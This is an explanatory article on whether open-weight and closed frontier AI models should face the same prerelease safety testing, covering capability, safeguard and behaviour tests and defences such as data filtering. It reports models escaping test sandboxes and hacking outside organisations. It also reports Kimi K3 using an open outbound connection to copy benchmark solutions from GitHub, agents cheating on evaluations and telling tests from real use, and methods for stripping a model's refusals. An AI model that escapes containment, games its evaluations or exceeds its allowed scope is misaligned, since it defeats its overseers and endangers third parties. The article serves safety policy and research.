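# Open-weight and closed frontier AI models: should both face the same safety testing before release?

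## Open weights, closed weights and what a prerelease test examines

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is mostly a very large collection of numbers called weights, which its developer sets by training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it and modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives access only through a service it controls. Both kinds now exist at or near the frontier, the highest general capability of any model at the time. Governments, developers and researchers disagree about whether both should face the same safety tests before release.

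The disagreement sharpened in 2026. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that the leading open-weight models had roughly the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Governments were also building testing programmes. In June, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary scheme under which companies submit their most advanced models for American government review. In August, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, officials told leading American developers that open-weight models would be exempt. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include the powerful ones.

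### Weights and what publishing them allows

A language model converts text into numbers, runs them through a long series of calculations, and uses the result to predict what text comes next. The weights are the adjustable numbers in those calculations, and a large model has billions of them. They start out arbitrary, and training gradually adjusts them over an enormous body of text to improve the predictions. Whatever the model has learned is stored in the weights, since nobody writes its knowledge or habits into it line by line.

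Finished weights are therefore expensive to produce and cheap to copy. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who downloads the weights pays none of that and needs only the hardware to run them. A hospital or law firm that runs the model itself can keep its data on its own machines and keep using a version it trusts, without worrying that the supplier will change or retire it.

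It can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of new examples. Bengio and colleagues cite adapting models to neglected minority languages and to medical note-taking as uses. But fine-tuning works just as well for making a model stop refusing dangerous requests. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 models under "abliterated", the usual word for a model whose refusals have been removed, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

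People often call such models "open source", but most of them do not meet the usual meaning of the term. Open-source software is code published under a licence that lets others use, change and redistribute it with few conditions. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would include the training code and training data, but most developers who publish weights withhold both. Meta's Llama models, for instance, have a restrictive licence and come with code for running the model but not for training it, so users can change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

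For safety testing, the weights matter more than the rest of what a developer releases. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, argue that access to weights lets people repurpose a model and that licence terms do little to stop them. Their example is the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly forbade. The ability to modify a model does not by itself separate open from closed, because some closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service while keeping the modified model on their servers.

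### What a developer controls after release

Every request to a closed model passes through systems that the developer runs or supervises, so after release the developer can still monitor use, ban accounts, update the safeguards and withdraw the model. In 2026, according to CBS News, Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, banned and reported the accounts, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. If the problem had been worse, the company could also have withdrawn the model.

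A developer that publishes weights gives up all four over every copy that someone else runs:

- It cannot monitor use, because the requests never reach it.
- It has no account to ban, because the user needs none.
- It can publish a version with better safeguards, but it cannot make anyone install it.
- It can take the weights off its own site, and a host such as Hugging Face can remove them too, which puts off casual users. Copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere remain.

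AISI describes the loss as permanent. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter defending open models, also acknowledges that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control".

Filters that screen requests and answers are separate programs on the developer's servers, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, remains in the downloaded weights, but AISI notes that users who have the weights can often reverse it easily.

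However, many open-weight developers also sell access to their models, and they have the same controls over that service as a closed developer. Closed developers keep their controls only as long as nobody else has the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. The controls can also block legitimate work. In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face's servers. The safeguards on leading closed models misclassified Hugging Face's investigation as an attack and blocked it, and Hugging Face turned to open-weight models for help.

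### What the tests measure, and who runs them

A prerelease test evaluates a model's dangers before the public can use or download it. There are three kinds of test, and each examines something different.

A capability test measures what a model can do at its best, with its refusals switched off or overcome. AISI has built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines on four subnets. A full attack on it has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model attempts the attack ten times, and AISI averages the number of steps completed. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier.

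This kind of test does not count refusals in a model's favor. When V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, declined some of AISI's shorter hacking tasks, the testers tried again until it complied. TechInformed reported that in a comparison with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the testers ran American closed models without the system-level safeguards that are on in the public versions. AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them. But its simulated networks have no active defenders, so a high score there does not prove that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

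A safeguard test measures how well refusals, filters and monitoring prevent misuse. In July 2026 AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, completed an assessment of GLM-5.2 (CAISI 2026). The model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American reference models did. It was somewhat better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's refusals. CAISI warned that users who run an open-weight model on their own hardware can get round its safeguards, whatever its score. An open-weight model's safeguard score therefore describes the weights on the day of publication, while a closed model's score describes the product customers will use.

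A behaviour test examines what a model does unprompted or under pressure, such as cheating on a task or going beyond the scope its users gave it. A tester might ask an agent, a model that operates a computer by itself, to repair a faulty program on a machine with a forbidden connection to an outside network, then count the runs in which the agent uses that connection. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had escaped secure test environments and hacked outside organisations, The Straits Times reported. Those escapes needed no hostile user and no published weights, so there is reason to run behaviour tests on both open-weight and closed models. But these are also the easiest tests for a model to fool. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so good conduct in a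 test is weaker evidence than bad conduct.

Developers run many of these tests themselves. In December 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of testing and repair tools that any developer can use, built with Microsoft and other partners, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). Developers also hire outsiders. Six companies that signed a safety accord with the Trump administration, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). AISI and CAISI test models for their governments.

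What outsiders can examine before release depends on their access to the model, which the developer controls unless a law requires it to grant access. Once the weights are public, anyone can test the model without permission, but the results can no longer prevent its release. CAISI finished its work on GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai had published the weights. Kimi K3 was an intermediate case. Moonshot released it as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers the model's hacking skills, was published while the weights were still private.

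### Three meanings of "the same testing"

"The same safety testing" can mean the same trigger for testing, the same tests or the same pass mark, and someone can accept one of these without accepting the others.

The trigger is the condition that makes a model subject to testing, such as the computing power used to train it, its score on some measure of capability, or its developer's revenue. A common trigger applies whether or not the weights will be public. The White House framework of August 2026 instead covered only closed-source models, according to people briefed on it who spoke to Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026).

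Bengio and colleagues argue that developers of open-weight models should use the established methods for closed models and add further tests, because hostile users can fine-tune an open-weight model to remove its protections.

The pass mark is the result a model must reach before its developer may release it. A testing programme can run without one. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the June order does not make public release conditional on government approval.

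Two models can face the same trigger for testing and the same tests, but different standards for release. Suppose that a law requires testing for any model that completes at least 10 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack. A closed model and an open-weight model each complete 20, so both must be tested. In the same safeguard test, each refuses 98 out of 100 requests for help with an attack. A regulator might approve the closed model on that result, since its developer can watch for people who get past the refusals and ban them. But the open-weight model's refusals last only until somebody retrains it, so the regulator might disregard them and require that an open-weight model complete no more than 15 steps. This one would fail because it completes 20.

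That regulator is being consistent when it uses one trigger and one set of tests but two pass marks. It aims to ensure that neither release leaves the public at greater risk than the other, and equal scores do not mean equal risk when one developer keeps controls that the other gives up. A critic could still dispute the facts behind the decision, arguing that monitoring and bans stop few determined attackers, or that equally capable models are already free to download, so one more changes little. Either point, if true, would be a reason to bring the two pass marks closer together.

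### The main positions

In a statement for Anthropic, whose models are closed, chief executive Dario Amodei says that all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should face mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment is how closely a model's behavior matches its developers' intentions). He would apply the same capability threshold to both kinds of model and test them for the same risks, but he does not specify what result would count as a pass.

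Others would exempt open-weight models. A 2026 Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke*, argues that identical treatment would "create paperwork without producing equal protection", because open-weight and closed releases have different life cycles and security properties.

Özcan and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same difference, that open-weight models need the stricter test. They argue that a developer should publish an advanced model's weights only if there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated.

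A fourth position is that testing should match a release's marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. The signatories of the letter Microsoft published lean this way when they ask for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", though they propose no prerelease test.

David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, rejects the premise of this debate. In an exchange that Fortune (2026) reported, he wrote that a regulatory agency for AI would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. He expects that models of every kind would wait in long queues for approval while Chinese developers faced no such constraint.

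## How publishing the weights changes what must be tested

Every safety test examines one version of a model. A closed model can be tested in the version the public will use, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can modify it, so the version that eventually does harm may be one that the developer didn't build and no tester saw.

### The version a user ends up running

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who works on the risks of open-weight models, thinks a developer can make a closed model very secure against misuse, though never perfectly secure, without much difficulty by combining refusal training, filters and monitoring (interview in Harvard Gazette, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, 2026). Some closed developers do less. He expects that a very large AI-enabled terrorist attack, if one happens, will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed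 one with poor safeguards. The safeguards of closed services are therefore worth testing, because some services would do badly.

People change downloaded weights for many ordinary reasons. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts the uses of AI models in research into eight groups and finds that five are possible only with the weights. Some researchers train a model further to widen its general knowledge. Others compress it to run more efficiently, or combine it with another model, for instance joining a text model to an image model. A user can also connect the model to a web browser or to a program that runs code. Any of these changes can make the model better at something dangerous as well as at the intended task, and the developer's prerelease scores don't cover the changed model.

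The change that matters most for misuse is removing a model's refusals, which is easy and common. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown, notes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that it sometimes takes only minutes. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports almost no guardrails on open-weight models modified in this way.

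But a model that refuses nothing is not necessarily dangerous. MacCarthy describes a demonstration in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its guardrails removed, how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, which shows that its refusals were gone. A capability test would be needed to find out whether the instructions would have worked.

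Before release, developers usually test a model with its safeguards intact, according to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025). The paper defines the "safety gap" as the difference in dangerous capability between that model and the same model with its safeguards removed, and it provides software to measure the gap. The researchers measured it in two open-weight families, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, at sizes from half a billion to 405 billion parameters, and found that it was wider in larger models. A developer that tests only with safeguards intact will therefore underestimate the danger most for its largest models, which are also the most likely to be near the frontier.

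MacCarthy disagrees with people who think safety controls on open models are pointless because users can remove them. He replies that users can also fine-tune the safety features out of closed models, and that the possibility of removal is no reason to leave safeguards out. He is right that safeguards still do some good, since many people will run a model exactly as they downloaded it, and a refusal may deter someone with little skill or patience. That is a reason to require safeguards, but a good refusal score is not evidence of what a determined attacker could do with the weights. The score would be more informative if developers could build safeguards that resist removal.

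### Results before and after safeguards

One way to deal with the problem is to test every model twice, which *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) proposes for both closed and open-weight developers. The first test measures the capabilities of a "pre-mitigation" version of the model, which refuses nothing. A developer may have to build this version specially, because companies often teach a model to refuse in the same training that makes it useful. The second test checks the safeguards of the finished model.

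Developers can use the two results together to decide how to release a model. If the first test reveals no dangerous capabilities, Bowen and colleagues consider the model probably safe to offer as a service or to publish, even if it is poor at refusing dangerous requests, although the developer should fix the refusals before building a more capable model. If the model has dangerous capabilities and complies with dangerous requests, the developer should not release it in any form until it has better safeguards. If it has dangerous capabilities but refuses reliably, it may be safe as a restricted service, but the developer should not give anyone the weights.

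Suppose a regulator tests models with 100 questions about the practical problems of making a biological weapon. It will allow a release if the version a hostile user can obtain answers no more than 40 correctly. A developer submits one model, and testers run it under four conditions. All the numbers are invented.

| Version tested | Correct answers out of 100 (invented) | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
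| Refusals and filters on | 3 | Any customer of the service |
| Refusals and filters on, after a week of jailbreak attempts | 12 | A persistent customer, until the developer bans the account |
| Refusals removed | 52 | Anyone who downloads the weights |
| Refusals removed, further training in biology, web browser added | 66 | Someone who downloads the weights and has skill and money |

The model passes if the developer keeps the weights and sells access, because the relevant score is then 12, but it fails if the developer publishes the weights, because the relevant score is then 66. A developer could publish the weights of a different model that scored 30 in the bottom row, even if that model had never refused a question.

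The gap between the bottom two rows could also change the release decision. If the limit were 60, a tester who only removed the refusals would record 52 and approve the release of a model that somebody could later modify to score 66. A critic might argue that the limit should depend on marginal risk, because other downloadable models may already score in the sixties, but that comparison would still require the bottom row.

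The lower rows also matter for closed models. Bowen and colleagues list jailbreaks, fine-tuning services and theft of the weights as three ways an outsider can reach abilities that a closed developer has tried to block. Researchers have repeatedly bypassed the moderation on fine-tuning services. When Bowen and colleagues wrote, Google was letting customers fine-tune two versions of its closed Gemini 1.5 model without restricting the training data, which made the safeguards trivial to remove. A closed model sold on those terms needs nearly the same test as an open-weight model. The main remaining difference is that the developer can still withdraw the service.

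### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Getting a number for the bottom row requires doing the retraining. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss, an open-weight model series it was preparing to publish. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call the method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They acted as a hostile user would and tried to make the model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

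For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and gave the model a web browser while training it on them by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. For cybersecurity, they trained it as an agent in a coding environment to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieves a hidden piece of text. They then compared the retrained models with other open-weight and closed models on tests of dangerous capability.

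Wallace and colleagues report that the retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below the "High" level of risk in its own safety policy. The margin was narrow on at least one biology test, which covered troubleshooting and practical know-how that laboratory workers seldom write down. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that gpt-oss-120b, the larger model in the series, scored 1.2 percentage points below o3. Two open-weight models that were already available, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, scored about the same. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. By Zhang's account, OpenAI's researchers concluded that publishing gpt-oss could add new biological risk. OpenAI published the weights in August 2025.

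The comparisons with o3 and with the other open-weight models support the release in different ways. OpenAI ran o3 as a service that it could monitor and withdraw, so a model that scores below o3 is not necessarily safe to make downloadable. The lower score is reassuring only if OpenAI was right to judge that o3's underlying abilities were below its danger level. The similar scores of R1-0528 and Kimi K2 help show how much the release added, since anyone could already download those models.

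OpenAI retrained its own product, judged the result and made the decision itself. But it probably retrained the model more skilfully than most attackers could have at the time, so the scores are probably not far below what attackers could have achieved in 2025. They may become too low later, because better prompts and better software around a model can raise its performance beyond what testers measured, as Bowen and colleagues point out, and people who keep a copy of gpt-oss can apply every later improvement to it. This kind of test also gets harder as open-weight models grow. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, against roughly 120 billion for gpt-oss-120b, so the same retraining would take far more computing power.

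The "worst case" also depends on who the attacker is assumed to be. Zhang argues that testers often leave this vague and should settle it before they begin, much as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial. He proposes describing the attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. The attacker in OpenAI's test most resembles a well-funded group with machine-learning specialists. A lone attacker without such training might get much less out of the same weights, and a state programme with years to work on them might get more. Two laboratories that test the same model may therefore disagree about its danger because they assumed different attackers.

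### How many developers test this way

Few tests are designed for open-weight models. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the American research organisation RAND in May 2026, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that existing evaluation methods, mostly designed for closed models, miss risks particular to open weights. They propose what they call proportional evaluation for open-weight models and check developers' practice against it for 37 model families released from 2025 through April 2026. One family met all four standards in the check, and most met none.

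That finding describes developers' habits and is not a count of dangerous models. A family of small models far behind the frontier could meet none of the standards and still harm nobody. Outside reviewers also have trouble telling a developer that never ran a test from one that ran it and published nothing. The review stopped at April 2026, before Z.ai published GLM-5.2 and Moonshot published Kimi K3, so it does not cover the strongest open-weight models of that summer.

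*Open technical problems in open-weight AI model risk management*, by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, starts from the same premise as the RAND paper, that open-weight models pose different problems for risk management than proprietary ones. The larger group that wrote it included the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and researchers from AISI. Casper led that group and was also one of the RAND paper's four authors, so the RAND paper is not fully independent support for the premise.

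An earlier survey suggests that closed developers leave gaps as well. When Bowen and colleagues examined company reports in early 2025, OpenAI had published results for its closed o1 model both with and without safeguards. Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with safeguards on. Anthropic had reported the capabilities of a "low-refusal" version of Claude 3 and 3.5, but not how well the finished safeguards worked. Among open-weight developers, Meta had disclosed one sentence about chemical, biological and nuclear risks for Llama 3.1, without specifying which version it had tested, and DeepSeek's documentation for V3 contained no safety evaluation. Those models are now old, and some of the companies have since changed their practice. But the survey is a reason to ask both kinds of developer for results with and without safeguards, and to give more importance to the results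 without safeguards when the weights will be public.

### Tests that carry over unchanged

Everything so far concerns misuse, where a hostile user chooses which version to run. When an agent accidentally deletes a company's files or leaves the system it was supposed to stay in, the person running it usually wanted it to behave and had no reason to remove its safety training. Tests for accidents should therefore use the version the developer ships, whether or not the weights are public. iAfrica quotes Zico Kolter, co-founder and chief scientist of the AI safety start-up Gray Swan, making this point about companies that run open-weight models on their own machines: "you want to know that by default, it has reasonable alignment built in".

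Kolter was speaking at the December 2026 launch of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which runs the same tests on closed and open-weight models. Gray Swan writes the tests, runs them on new releases and publishes the results. It keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks, or fixed sets of tasks, and has reports on 78 models. For one benchmark, Gray Swan gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, measured the share of runs in which the agent cheated, and averaged the shares.

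OpenAI's closed GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Google's closed Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%, according to iAfrica, which drew on reporting by TechCrunch. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that two closed models cheated even more often: SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7, in 50.9% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 62.8%. A testing programme would have had to include both open-weight and closed models to find all of these bad results.

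A second benchmark, CheatBench, shows a similar pattern. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, built it to measure how often agents take shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key or copying a competitor's work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives a cheating probability of 78% for Grok and 75% for both Gemini, which is closed, and DeepSeek, which publishes its weights. Claude Opus 5.5 was lowest at 11%. The percentages are not comparable with Gray Swan's because the tasks differ, but the models don't divide neatly into open and closed on either benchmark, and how a company trains its models seems to matter more than whether it publishes the weights.

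The division is clearer for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. The user is the victim and has good reason to keep the model's defences in place, so the shipped version's score matters for open-weight models too. Within 15 attacks, Gray Swan's testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, iAfrica reports. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Open models were generally more vulnerable. Gray Swan developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia but says that it pays for the public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Nvidia's model came last, which suggests that the partnership did not win it favourable treatment.

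Other scores on the same tracker do not carry over in this way. In November 2026 Gray Swan invited the public to try to jailbreak a group of models, and 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. The success rate was 0.3% for the model that was hardest to jailbreak, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% for the easiest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. At 0.3%, an attacker fails more than 300 times on average for each success, and a closed model's developer can notice those failures if it monitors its service. Someone who has downloaded a model can make unlimited attempts in private, or remove the model's refusals so that they don't need a jailbreak.

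Behaviour tests are also limited, because agents may act differently outside them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to make results informative beyond the settings of a test. Stanford researcher Anka Reuel added that results become less reliable as testers move from a single model to a system built around it, and then to several agents working together. These problems affect both open-weight and closed models, but the developer of an open-weight model knows less about what people will build with it. A company that fine-tunes the weights for its own work may also change the model's behaviour unintentionally, so it would be wise to rerun the tests on its version.

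### The escape of Kimi K3

In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model, left its test environment, as several closed models had done that summer. Frontier Security, an American research firm, was testing the model's defensive hacking skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* gives the fullest account. The sandbox blocked incoming traffic but not outgoing requests, which Kimi K3 detected while inspecting its environment. It used standard tools to reach the code-sharing site GitHub, found the benchmark's reference solutions there and submitted them as its answers. It did not break into anyone's systems.

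Business Standard says the sandbox was built on AISI's benchmark software, while Avcioglu (2026), in *Chinese AI model escapes UK government testing sandbox, researchers say*, says AISI operated it. It was misconfigured, and the model needed no special skill to get out. The incident is better evidence of a readiness to cheat than of hacking ability. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, called it "specification gaming", meeting a task's literal requirements while missing its purpose.

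The incidents do not establish Singer's further claim that Kimi K3 lacks the guardrails that closed developers give their models. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* notes that the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents involved unreleased models or ones whose safeguards testers had deliberately lowered, whereas Frontier was testing a model that anyone could use. Some of those closed models went on to attack outside organisations, and Kimi K3 did not. To find out whether the public versions of closed models behave better, someone would have to test them in the same faulty sandbox.

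MacCarthy cites an accident involving a closed model to argue that such tests should cover both open-weight and closed models. During a cybersecurity test, a mistake by an outside testing company gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 access to the internet, and the model altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy finds it absurd that the successor should face less testing for this kind of accident as a result. The argument is hard to rebut where accidents are concerned, because publishing a model's weights does not make it less likely to attack a stranger's website.

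### The last chance to test

For an open-weight model, a test result can change what everyone gets only if it arrives before the weights are published. Meta disclosed the Muse Spark breach on 5 August 2026, nearly four weeks after opening the model to outside developers, but it still ran the service and could respond. Frontier's report on Kimi K3 came out two days later, when the weights were already public and Moonshot could no longer change the copies other people had saved.

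This matters more because test results are often inconclusive. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal danger but "cannot show that it is safe". In the same month Anthropic acknowledged that, even after extensive evaluation, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction, but it released the model as a closed service anyway. A closed developer can keep testing after release and tighten the safeguards if it finds a problem. An open-weight developer with the same doubt has to resolve it before release or accept it permanently, which is a reason to ask for more evidence before publishing weights than before launching a service.

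Closed developers also face a timing problem, because a model can do harm before any customer uses it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, made this argument in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Crash tests before sale make sense for cars because cars mainly endanger their buyers, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal the weights, employees may secretly misuse the model, or agents may sabotage research and try to copy their own weights to outside computers. Testing just before release is too late to prevent any of these. METR still considers pre-release testing necessary, but it also wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before wide internal use, and to monitor that use and protect the weights. The incidents of 2026 support part of this warning,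 since some of the models that attacked outside organisations had not yet gone on sale.

METR's argument applies to open-weight developers too, because they also run their models internally before anyone else has them. The main exception is theft, which matters less if the company was about to publish the weights anyway. Theft still matters a great deal if the model has failed its test and the company has decided not to release it.

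A developer can also offer a model to the public as a service for some time before publishing its weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. In the meantime, outsiders can test the model, and the developer can still decide to withhold the weights.

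## Whether safeguards can be built to survive release

If a model has dangerous skills, the decision to publish its weights depends on whether any safeguard will remain in them after release. If none will, applying the same limit on dangerous skills to open-weight and closed models would in effect ban open-weight release above some level of capability, while a closed model with the same skills could still pass.

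At least one critic reads common testing as a ban. When Anthropic called for mandatory tests in July 2026, it also said it opposed banning open-weight models. Masnick (2026) replied on the technology blog Techdirt, accusing the company in the headline of just wanting to "Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei writes that whether the risk of open models can be mitigated "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". This approach is fair only if developers have some method that could get a capable open-weight model through the test.

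The survey by Casper and colleagues covers the candidate safeguards and sets out 16 unsolved technical problems, from the choice of training data to tracing modified copies after release. Casper and colleagues concede that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a safeguard can at most make misuse harder. With open weights, one person can remove the safeguards and post the modified copy for everyone else to use, as people have done with the thousands of "abliterated" models on Hugging Face.

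### Training a model to resist retraining

Ordinary refusal training changes how a model answers but leaves most of its underlying knowledge in place, so a little retraining brings back the harmful answers. Tamper-resistant training is meant to prevent this. In one version, the developer retrains a copy of the model on harmful examples, as an attacker would, measures how much harmful ability the copy has recovered, and adjusts the original so that the same attack recovers less next time. In another, called circuit breaking, the developer trains the model so that harmful requests disrupt its internal calculations and it can't produce a coherent answer.

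Researchers had proposed dozens of such methods by 2025, with poor results. Teams often reported that their own defences withstood thousands of harmful examples. According to Casper and colleagues, even the best defences failed within several hundred steps when other teams attacked them (a step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples). Defences that lasted longer tended to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency.

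Later tests were hardly more encouraging. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tried nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models and searched for the most damaging version of each. It counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, since a badly impaired model is little use to a criminal. It then rated the attacked model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 is a full, specific and convincing answer.

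Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, including five versions of Meta's Llama 3 with published defences built in. A defence called TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on the general-knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of that drop came from the model not answering in the requested format. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to retrain in preliminary tests.

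Some defences did help against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples in the data. After Hossain and colleagues tuned one of them for that attack, it cut the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. When a company fine-tunes a model on customer emails, a few of them nasty, the process is more like the weak attack than the strong one. These methods may therefore be worth using against accidents, but a regulator could not rely on them against someone who wants the model to do harm.

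### Leaving the dangerous material out

With data filtering, the developer removes documents on a dangerous subject before training begins, so that the model never learns it. An attacker who downloads the weights then has to find material on the subject and train the model on it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). To filter the training data, they used a program to search every document for terms associated with dangerous biology, such as "pathogen". A small language model then judged whether documents containing at least two of these terms really dealt with the subject. For the strictest filter, the team skipped this second check and removed every document with at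 least two terms, about 8% of the main training set. The two-stage filter took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The team worked with what it calls proxy knowledge instead of actual weapons instructions. It filtered out facts that are close to weapons work but fairly harmless in themselves, such as which modified viruses are good at carrying genes into cells. The filtered models did about as well as chance when they had to judge possible answers without seeing a list of choices. They withstood 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on about 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as the older defences in the comparison. The team observed no loss of ability outside biology.

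The retraining took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which many attackers could afford. O'Brien and colleagues think the training text would be harder to get. They used an existing collection of 24,453 documents, part of a set of data and tests that had cost more than $200,000 to make, and compiling truly dangerous material would require experts. That would be a serious obstacle for someone working alone, but a very minor one for a state weapons programme that already employs virologists.

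Filtering fails when the attacker supplies the missing information. The team used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but every defence failed when the team both retrained a model and supplied the abstract. A filtered model with a web browser may therefore be able to look up what it never learned, so a capability test should give it the browser and the documents.

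O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper can read it without the model. That is less reassuring if the reader is a novice who needs the model to explain the paper. But a model without knowledge of virology may be worse at finding the right paper and spotting errors in it, as a human novice would be. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

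It is also uncertain whether the result would hold for frontier models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment. Casper and colleagues list as open questions whether larger models need more extensive filtering and whether they can infer dangerous facts from harmless text. They also report that filtering was ineffective when OpenAI tried it on gpt-oss. Developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how, so it is hard to tell whether filtering itself was at fault or the way it was done.

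### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Filtering training data suits precise knowledge that appears in a small share of the documents. The practical details of altering a virus are mostly in specialised papers, and a model trained without them can still write a contract or explain photosynthesis. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is much less effective against general tendencies, such as being rude or complying with harmful requests, because these don't depend on particular facts.

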